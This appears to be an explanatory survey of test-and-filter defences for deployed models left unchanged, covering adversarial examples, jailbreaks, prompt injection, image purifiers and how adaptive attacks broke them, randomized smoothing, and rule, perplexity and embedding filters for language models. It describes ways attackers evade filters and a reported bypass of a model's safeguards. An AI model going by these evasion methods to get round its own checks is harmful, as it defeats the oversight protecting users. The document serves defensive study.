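# Input filtering and adversarial testing as defences for deployed machine-learning models without retraining

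## What is being defended, and why leave the model unchanged?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the program on data. Once the model is in service, anyone who can send it inputs can also look for inputs that make it fail. One way to protect the model without changing its weights is to combine adversarial testing with an input filter. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, testers deliberately search for failures. The input filter inspects each input and passes, blocks or alters it before the model answers. The operator uses the failures that testers find to improve the filter. Here, "frozen model" means the model behind the filter, whose weights stay unchanged, and "test-and-filter defence" means the combination of testing and filtering.

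The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces adversarial attacks on spam-filter classifiers to 2004 and an effective method of attacking neural networks to 2013. Its review also notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some of modern cryptography has, so defenders mostly adopt measures because they appear to work. The case for any particular filter therefore depends on test results and how hard the testers tried to defeat it.

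### A fixed function and three ways to attack it

A model can be written as a function f with weights θ that maps an input x to an output f(x). For an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values and f(x) is a label such as "stop sign". For a language model, x is all the text it receives (the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, any documents the system has fetched) and f(x) is a reply. Freezing the model means keeping θ constant. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's life into five stages and describes the defender as having less to work with at either end than in the middle. Before training, the defender has only data and a design. At inference, when the finished model answers queries, the defender controls only the inputs. The remaining options are to reject a malicious input or correct it.

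An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. If f labels the image x correctly, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size that counts as slight. One common norm takes the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no pixel may change by more than 8, and a person would normally see the same picture. Other norms add up the change across the whole image.

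The definition is convenient for mathematics but fits real attacks rather loosely. NIST describes black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition. Both change a few pixels a great deal. NIST also describes a study in which researchers picked 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. A filter that works for every δ within ε may therefore still fail against a blurred logo.

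Text has no natural ε, because the number of words changed does not determine how much the meaning changes, so attacks on language models are defined by what they achieve. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a mild example, a school runs a tutoring assistant that has been told to withhold the answers to set exercises. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the assistant writes it. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain, because an attacker who finds one does not have to start again with each question.

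A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, meant to redirect it. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a page of recipes that contains, in lettering too pale to notice, a request that any AI end its summary with a limerick, and the assistant adds one. NIST attributes the problem to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. It calls this kind of injection indirect, and calls it direct when the user types the overriding instructions. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, so the plain term is best kept for the indirect kind. A filter against jailbreaks inspects the user's message, because the user is the attacker, but a filter against prompt injection has to inspect the recipe page, because the user is the victim and their message is innocent.

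### Reasons to leave the weights alone

The obvious way to fix a faulty model is to retrain it. A standard method is adversarial training, which changes the model's weights by training it on attacks. Several practical obstacles make retraining difficult.

Many defenders have no access to the model's weights. *STEP* (2026) is a method for detecting backdoors in audio models. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model before it is deployed. The method assumes a defender who can query a hosted model but receives only a label, without confidence scores, access to the weights or permission to retrain. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, similarly notes that customers of closed models can neither inspect nor control them and have to use them as supplied. Backdoors are a different threat from the three above, but the customer's position is the same for all of them.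 Such a customer can filter inputs but cannot use any method that changes the weights.

For those who do hold the weights, retraining takes a lot of time and computation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, estimate that the initial training of a large model takes weeks to months. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, requires less computation, but adversarial training adds to any round because it generates new attacks at every step. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) objects that the owner must repeat this work for every model that needs protection. It proposes training one external network to clean up images before they reach several classifiers. Zheng, Bao and colleagues, in *PlugAT*, similarly criticise standard adversarial training for text classifiers because it modifies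 every parameter, which makes it poorly suited to models already in service. The deployed model also remains vulnerable during retraining.

Retraining can also damage what already worked. NIST lists lower accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training and describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows this trade-off in Magika, Google's file-type classifier, which resisted attacks better but made more mistakes on harmless files when trained on larger perturbations. A blocking filter cannot reduce accuracy on the inputs it passes, because f answers them exactly as before. It can block harmless inputs, but the operator can undo that by switching the filter off.

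Compressed models can also be hard to fine-tune. Before releasing a model, engineers often prune it (delete weights that contribute little) or quantise it (store the weights with fewer digits) so that it runs faster on cheaper hardware. To fine-tune it later, the operator may have to return to the full-sized original, train that, compress it again and repeat the acceptance tests. This is a serious obstacle for a firm that bought a model already installed on a device, but much less so for a developer that keeps the original.

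Leaving the model unchanged also lets large developers serve several groups of customers with one set of weights. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that stop the model from answering many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved organisations, had some of those safeguards lifted. The November versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the restrictions were built entirely into the weights, the company would need two models. Fable does not rely on filtering alone, however, since Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests.

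The disadvantage of leaving the model unchanged is that the flaw remains. The model is still as vulnerable to any attack that gets past the filter, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Only the protected model stays frozen

"Without retraining" is easy to misread. It describes the protected model, while the filter in front may go through training again and again.

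*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) applies adversarial training to an image filter instead of the classifier. The filter is a purifier, which repairs a suspect input rather than rejecting it. The method starts with a trained classifier with parameters θ_f and a trained purifier with parameters θ_g, then holds θ_f fixed and updates θ_g on attacks. The training loss adds an adversarial loss to the purifier's original loss. The original loss keeps the purifier's output close to a normal image, and the adversarial loss penalises the purifier when the frozen classifier gets the repaired image wrong.

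For language models, the usual filter is a guard model, a generally smaller language model that classifies text as allowed or not. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, fine-tuned a guard with 8 billion parameters and placed it in front of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders do not have. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), trained their filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about harmful and permissible content. To cover a new threat, the developer can amend the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing the protected model. This reduces the training needed because the filters are smaller or easier to replace than the protected model, but a defender who cannot train anything has to use simpler filters.

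### The wrapper, and how to score it

Most filters compute a score s(x), which is higher the more suspicious the input looks. The operator fixes a threshold τ, and the filtered system F becomes a wrapper around the model:

F(x) = f(x) if s(x) < τ; otherwise F(x) = a refusal.

One variation adds a purifier g, so the system returns f(g(x)). Another passes the request to a different model, which can be more useful than refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Some systems also check the model's output.

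Under this formula, an attack succeeds only if the input scores below τ and also makes f fail, since the model may itself refuse an input that the filter misses. Evaluators therefore report two separate measures. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed against the whole system. The attack success rate can be counted by attempt or by goal, and the two results can differ enormously. The rate by goal matters more to an attacker who is willing to keep trying. If testers pursue 10 forbidden goals with 50 attempts each, and reach 8 of the goals exactly once, the success rate is 8 in 500, or 1.6%, by attempt and 80% by goal.

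For a given score function s, lowering the threshold τ blocks more attacks but also more harmless inputs. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that are probably benign. This "safety margin", wider than in any of its earlier launches, is intended to ensure that a prompt that just gets past the classifiers would most likely obtain something harmless. Training a better s can instead reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked inputs. After fine-tuning their guard, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to aim for the original system's refusal rate, so that they could tell whether the guard had improved or merely become stricter.

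A system's score also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and parameters, and can compute which change to an input would do most damage. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Even so, NIST notes that recent black-box methods fool classifiers with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000. Many attackers fall in between, and a wrapper creates more such cases, because an attacker may have a public copy of the guard model but know nothing about the model behind it.

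In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the attack to a particular defence, using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. The attacker does not need white-box access, because seeing which prompts get blocked provides feedback. NIST asks evaluators to test defences against strong adaptive attacks because researchers have repeatedly published defences that did well against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

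### The test-and-filter loop

Since no filter catches everything, the defence works as a cycle.

1. Testers attack the whole system, filter included, and record what gets through.
2. Someone confirms the failure, by checking that the label really is wrong or that the reply really contains help the model should have refused.
3. Engineers update the filter with a new rule, new training examples or a different threshold.
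4. They run the updated filter on harmless traffic and count what it blocks.
5. The operator deploys it in front of the unchanged model.
6. Testers start again, with the old attack, with variations on it and with new ideas.

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark that simulates a short version of this cycle. It gives a defence a few successful jailbreaks to adapt to, then tests it on new attempts that use the same strategies and on unseen variants of those strategies. For the fourth step it uses WildChat, a public collection of real queries to ChatGPT, with inappropriate content removed. The benchmark assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, through a slower review than live traffic allows. This assumption is important because the operator can't update the defence in response to a jailbreak that nobody notices.

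Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of one full cycle, which took place in public in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The company confirmed the bypass but judged it minor because weaker models, including some of its own, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted these extra false alarms and promised to reduce them. The government lifted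 the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to the model on July 1. The company also announced a programme through which outside researchers can submit further bypasses.

The repair took less than three weeks. But the 99% is the catch rate for one technique that the people who trained the classifier already knew about, not for attacks in general.

### Why rare attacks make false positives expensive

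The fourth step of the loop, the check on harmless traffic, matters more than its place in the list suggests, because when attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most blocks wrong. If 100 of a service's million daily queries are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless queries will stop an average of 95 attacks a day and block about 1,000 harmless queries. Only about 9% of its blocks will be correct.

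Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05%, with the filter still stopping 95 attacks, would cut the wrongly blocked queries to about 500 and raise the share of correct blocks to about 16%. Improving the catch rate has far less effect. If the filter caught all 100 attacks but the false-positive rate stayed at 0.1%, about 9% of its blocks would be correct, the same as before. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to drop below 0.01%, or one harmless query in 10,000.

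These rates are close to those of real systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Their final system, running on live traffic, flagged 0.05% of it, against 0.38% for the previous generation. On a million queries a day, that is the difference between 500 flags and 3,800. (A flag rate on live traffic counts correct and mistaken flags together, so it lies slightly above the false-positive rate. With attacks this rare the gap is small.)

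A block is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. In the first example, an operator who suspended every user whose query the filter blocked would punish users for about ten harmless queries for each real attack, and human reviewers would have to read harmless queries and attacks in the same proportion.

Rates per query also understate what users notice. If errors fell at random, someone sending 50 harmless queries a day through a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is a rate per session and cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% above. In practice, errors fall on people whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden topic. At launch, Anthropic chose to divert most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model,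 and it revised the biology safeguards in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the revision cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic expected the revision to help with questions such as how to read a lab result.

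## How do filters for image classifiers work, and have they held up?

A filter in front of an image classifier can either reject a suspicious picture or repair it and let the classifier label the result. Researchers published many filters of both kinds in 2017, but most failed within about a year, once other researchers designed attacks that accounted for the filters. Newer purifiers, which repair pictures, are harder to attack, but it is unclear how much protection that difficulty provides. One method, randomized smoothing, provides a narrow mathematical guarantee.

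Most of the experiments used two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels square. A few used ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Rejection: feature squeezing

Digital images contain more detail than anyone needs to recognise what is in them. A greyscale pixel has 256 possible values, yet a handwritten digit is perfectly legible in pure black and white. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that the surplus detail gives an attacker room to work in. Removing it should leave the label of a genuine image alone but often change the label of an adversarial one. Their filter checks for this, using the frozen classifier itself:

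1. Run the classifier on the image x and keep its full output p(x), a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1.
2. Make a simplified copy, x′. One "squeezer" reduces the number of shades that a pixel can have. Another, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks.
3. Run the classifier on the copy to get p(x′).
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two lists. The score s(x) = ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖₁ runs from 0, when the outputs agree exactly, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. With several squeezers, the highest score counts.
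5. Reject the image if s(x) exceeds the threshold τ. Otherwise return the label of the original image.

Suppose the classifier gives the original picture a 90% chance of being a truck and a 10% chance of being a ship, and gives the simplified copy 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of about 1.14 for CIFAR-10, so their filter would reject this picture.

They set each threshold using only genuine images, aiming for a false-positive rate of no more than 5%. The filter therefore needs no training and no examples of attacks. The median filter on its own lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images from 95% to 89%. Returning the original label avoids this loss, because the median filter then affects only the score.

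Different squeezers work against different attacks. Reducing MNIST digits to black and white raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% on an attack that changes many pixels moderately. It did nothing against an attack that changes a few pixels drastically, and the median filter worked much better on that attack. The best combinations detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false-positive rates of about 4%, 5% and 8%. Those false-positive rates are far too high for a service where attacks are rare.

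On CIFAR-10, the combined filter caught only 21% of successful attacks by the fast gradient sign method, even though that method is one of the oldest and crudest. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because their squeezers suit small perturbations and the method makes larger ones. More importantly, all these detection rates were measured against attackers who did not know about the filter.

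### Repair: from autoencoders to diffusion models

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) rejects some images and repairs the rest. It mainly uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on genuine images, so it rebuilds those well and unusual images badly. MagNet measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ and rejects the image if it is too large. Otherwise it passes the rebuilt image AE(x) to the classifier, on the theory that rebuilding moves a slightly altered image back towards the genuine ones. For CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's outputs before and after rebuilding, much as feature squeezing does.

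MagNet did very well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the filter. One of the strongest attacks of the time cut the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%. With MagNet, the system either rejected or correctly labelled 94% of the same images. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

Meng and Chen also tested the repairing part alone against an attacker who knew the autoencoder, and accuracy dropped to zero. They thought this more or less unavoidable, so they borrowed from cryptography the idea of keeping something secret. They trained eight autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random for each test, which brought accuracy back to about 81%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker had prepared each image against only one of the eight. MagNet picked that one an eighth of the time and got almost everything wrong.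 The rest of the time it got about 92% right, which brings the average to about 81%.

A more determined attacker could design images to fool many autoencoders at once. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did this using autoencoders they trained themselves, without seeing the defender's autoencoders. The images fooled the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. Attacks often work across separately trained models, a property called transferability, which is a serious problem for any filter whose security depends on secret parameters.

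The same study also broke a purifier called APE-GAN, using an attack that made it move images further from the originals instead of repairing them. The attacked images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it.

Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a much more powerful generative model. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures step by step, and can eventually produce a picture from noise alone. Their purifier, DiffPure, starts by adding noise to the input:

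x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z.

Here z is random noise, and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image is kept. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the frozen classifier labels the result. If the attacker changed the image by δ, the first step shrinks that change to √a · δ and adds much larger noise, so the diffusion model should rebuild the image without the change. The value of a must be small enough for the noise to hide the attack, but large enough to keep the details that distinguish one breed of dog from another.

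*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes in the input. It suggests that they mostly smooth a perturbation into a consistent direction, which weakens it, and rarely reverse it to recover the original image. An attacker might therefore be able to find changes that survive the smoothing.

### What happened when attackers knew about the filter

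Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran the broadest test of the early detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They attacked ten detectors from seven papers, varying how much the attacker knew about each detector. Six of the ten proved much weaker than advertised even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector but used a stronger attack than its designers had tried. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of genuine images.

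An attacker with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Each attack worked in broadly the same way, by searching for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst, which is not very surprising, since a second network can be fooled for the same reasons as the first.

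Some of the failures show what the detectors had measured. One detector relied on a statistical difference between genuine and attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank margins of MNIST images, where attacks tended to leave faint marks. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank margins. Another detector estimated how typical an image was of its supposed class. On CIFAR-10, it scored the attacked version as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

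The best of the ten detectors used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. An adversarial image's label should change between runs more often than a genuine image's. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, which made the defence look far stronger than it was. After they changed the quantity that the attack optimised, it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than without the defence, but these were still invisible. They considered this the only detector not completely broken.

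He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak filters could add up to a strong one. They defeated all three combinations they tried, including feature squeezing, where their attacks succeeded on every test image from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The altered CIFAR-10 images had an average detector score of 0.168, against 0.225 for the unaltered ones, so by the detector's measure they looked more normal than the genuine images. The researchers also combined three unrelated detectors and found that attacks on one often worked on another. Images made to fool one detector also fooled a second 96% of the time, but images made to fool the second fooled the first only 21% of the time.

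The table gives the average change, measured as Euclidean distance, that knowledgeable attackers had to make to an image with and without a filter. The attacks worked on all or nearly all images in every row. Models and attack goals differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Filter | Images | Without filter | With filter | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | Carlini and Wagner |
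| Detector reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | Carlini and Wagner |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | Carlini and Wagner |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Carlini and Wagner |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 | He and colleagues |
| Three detectors together | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | He and colleagues |

Xu and colleagues disputed the result on feature squeezing. They reran the attack on their own MNIST classifier with a far lower threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images, often by altering digits so heavily that a person would notice. When they capped the change to any pixel at 0.3 of the brightness range, the success rate fell to 1%.

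The objection is reasonable for digits. He et al. needed an average distance of 4.76 to beat the combined filter on MNIST, or roughly 17% of the brightness range per pixel. But on CIFAR-10 their average was about 1%, which is too little to see, and Xu et al. did not run the adaptive attack there. A follow-up, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), defeated the joint detector with minimal visual distortion by using stronger settings of existing attacks.

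### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, adjusts the whole image accordingly, and repeats this many times. A filter can disrupt this calculation without making the system more robust. For example, if a filter rounds pixel values, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to adjust the pixels. The adversarial examples still exist, but they are harder to find using gradients.

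*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) showed how often designers had mistaken this effect for robustness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the three forms the paper described. Gradients can be "shattered", meaning missing or wrong, as with rounding. They can be random, because the defence randomises the input or the network. They can also vanish or explode, because the defence feeds an image through a network repeatedly.

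For each form, Athalye and colleagues developed a way around the obstacle, such as substituting a smooth approximation or averaging over the randomness. They tested these methods on nine defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Their attacks stayed within the limits on image changes that each defence claimed to withstand.

### Diffusion purifiers in 2025 and 2026

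Diffusion purifiers hide gradients by adding fresh random noise to every image and, in some cases, running a large network several hundred times in a row. Calculating an exact gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory. One shortcut from 2018 is to calculate the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this works against blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change an image. It works poorly against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. A designer who tests a diffusion purifier only with this shortcut will overestimate how well it resists attacks.

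More careful evaluations have been less favourable. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a comprehensive re-evaluation which found that earlier work had overestimated the gains from diffusion models. *FlowPure* (2025), which itself proposes a new purifier, says such overestimates are frequent. It identifies DiffHammer, an attack that exploits the most vulnerable paths through the random purification process, as the strongest test then available. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes random purifiers as particularly susceptible when the attacker computes gradients accurately, and presents a way to compute exact gradients within ordinary memory limits. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) also says that leading diffusion purifiers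 remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

Designers have responded with new versions, including some that expose the diffusion model to adversarial noise during training. Testing them properly still takes so much computation that *NADD* (2026), which introduces one such purifier, reports accuracy under adaptive attack on just 512 randomly chosen images. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is around four percentage points either way, so an apparent gain of two or three points over a rival may be chance. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, notes that one earlier team had tested its improved defence only against the attack that broke the previous version.

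The accuracy measured in such a test is an upper limit. If a purified classifier stays correct on 60% of attacked images, a better attack can only lower that figure. On the present evidence, diffusion purifiers help against attackers who prepare their images for the classifier alone, and they make other attacks require much more computing power. But an attacker with a copy of the purifier and plenty of computing power may push accuracy below any of the published figures.

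### Why detection is not an easy way out

If one ignores computing time, rejecting an altered image is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it seems, even though the filter only has to notice that something is wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Florian Tramèr, 2021) proved that if there is a detector that is robust at distance ε, there is also a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2.

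Suppose a system that either labels an image or rejects it is robust around a genuine image x. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either correctly labels or rejects any image within ε of x. One can use this system to build a classifier that never rejects. Given an image u, the new classifier searches the images within ε/2 of u until it finds one that the original system accepts, then returns the label the system gives that image.

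Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, producing u. The search must find an input v that the system accepts, because the system accepts x and x lies within ε/2 of u. Since v is within ε/2 of u, and u is within ε/2 of x, v is at most ε from x. The system accepted v, so by assumption it labels v correctly. The new classifier therefore gives the right answer for every change to x of up to ε/2.

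Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search an astronomical number of images, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. For example, if a detector holds up on 90% of images against changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, then a classifier must exist that holds up on at least 90% of images against changes of up to 8 levels. If the best robust classifiers built so far fall far short of that, a paper claiming such a detector is implicitly claiming a breakthrough in classification as well.

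Such a claim could still be true, because Tramèr's result does not rule out that detecting attacks takes far less computation than classifying them correctly. But given how the detectors of 2017 fared, it is more likely that the paper's own tests used a weak attack.

### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee for small changes

All the test results above depend on how good the attacker was. Randomized smoothing gives a bound that holds against any attacker, even one who knows everything about the system. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

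A frozen classifier trained on clean pictures does badly on noisy ones. Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, dealt with this by training a denoiser and placing it in front of the classifier. Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, so the defender need not train anything. Their method has similar components to DiffPure but adds a vote over many noisy copies, which makes a proof of robustness possible whatever denoiser the defender uses.

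Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

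The formula follows from how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, and the votes can't change much. In the worst case, the shift subtracts ‖δ‖/σ from Φ⁻¹(pA) and adds the same amount to Φ⁻¹(pB), so the two labels tie when ‖δ‖ equals R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could move that far by changing a single colour value by 64% of its range. The same distance spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture changes each by about 3 brightness levels out of 255. On a colour photograph 224 pixels square, the change is less than half a level.

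The guarantee applies to one image at a time and covers only changes shorter than R. Within that radius the label is stable, but it may still be wrong. A sticker on a road sign or a cropped logo will usually be far outside the radius, where the theorem gives no assurance. The operator can try to widen the radius by raising σ, but this helps only while the classifier can still recognise the denoised copies. At σ = 0.5, the noise's standard deviation is already half the full brightness range, so the classifier will probably lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

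The other drawback is the amount of computation. The operator has to estimate pA by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that pA is above about 0.933. Since pB is at most 1 − pA, this gives a radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to about 1.6. Each copy has to go through both the denoiser and the classifier, so a service that labels a million images a day would need 100 million runs of each to obtain even the smaller radius.

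## How do filters for language models decide what to block?

Filters for language models range from lists of forbidden phrases to models as capable as the one they protect. Each computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The score may measure the characters in the text, how predictable the text is, its general topic, or the protected model's internal activity as it processes the text, and this choice largely determines what the filter misses.

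### Pattern rules

The filters that need the least computation use regular expressions, patterns that each match a family of similar strings. Attackers disguise their wording, so these filters usually clean up the text first. The one described in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) converts look-alike letters from other alphabets into Latin ones, changes digits that stand for letters back into those letters, and decodes common encodings such as Base64. It then checks the result against 93 expressions in seven categories, such as attempts to extract the developer's instructions or to misuse tools.

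Rules run in less than a millisecond, and an engineer can see exactly why one flagged a text. They also raise few false alarms. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested 75 handwritten rules on attempts to override a model's instructions. Of the texts flagged, 99.2% were attacks, but the rules caught only 14.1% of all attacks. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, found similarly that five rules applied to legal contracts caught 22% of planted instructions and wrongly flagged 2 of 1,193 contracts. Rules catch the wording that their authors anticipated, so an attacker can usually evade them by rephrasing.

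### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is on average. For a text of n tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, and at 1/1,000 it would be 1,000.

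Perplexity filters became popular in 2023 in response to attacks that use a program to find a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. These strings are mostly gibberish, and about 90% of them have a perplexity above 1,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter with its threshold set at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. It caught practically all of the attacks. A second version, which checked ten tokens at a time so that a long normal passage could not hide a short burst of gibberish, caught all of them. But the first version also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the second flagged 9%, because any clumsy or ungrammatical writing raises perplexity, whatever the writer intends.

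Perplexity filters miss fluent attacks because they measure how predictable a prompt's tokens are and ignore its meaning. A jailbreak that asks the model to play a character consists of normal sentences, whose tokens are about as predictable as those of any other story. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 such jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and found that their perplexity was within or below the range of harmless prompts. Their filter caught none of them at any of five thresholds. The paper reports this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but those records are the same 100 prompts counted for six models and five thresholds. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these prompts would also block most harmless ones.

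Jain and colleagues found that the attack programs of 2023 had difficulty producing strings that were both fluent and effective. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't have this difficulty.

### Classifiers on text embeddings

To catch reworded attacks, a filter needs some measure of meaning. An embedding model provides one by converting a text into a list of numbers, e(x), such that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. A simple classifier can then learn which regions of this space contain attacks. Logistic regression, for example, computes

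s(x) = sigmoid(w · e(x) + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that known attacks score close to 1 and harmless texts close to 0. *JavelinGuard* (2025) explains that developers can leave the embedding model unchanged and train only the small classifier on top, so this kind of filter takes little computation to build and update.

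Such simple methods can do surprisingly well. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a study at the chipmaker NVIDIA that combined embeddings with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. On a collection of jailbreaks it achieved an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.30 for PromptGuard, a small guard model from Meta. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a filter catches most attacks and most of what it flags really is an attack.)

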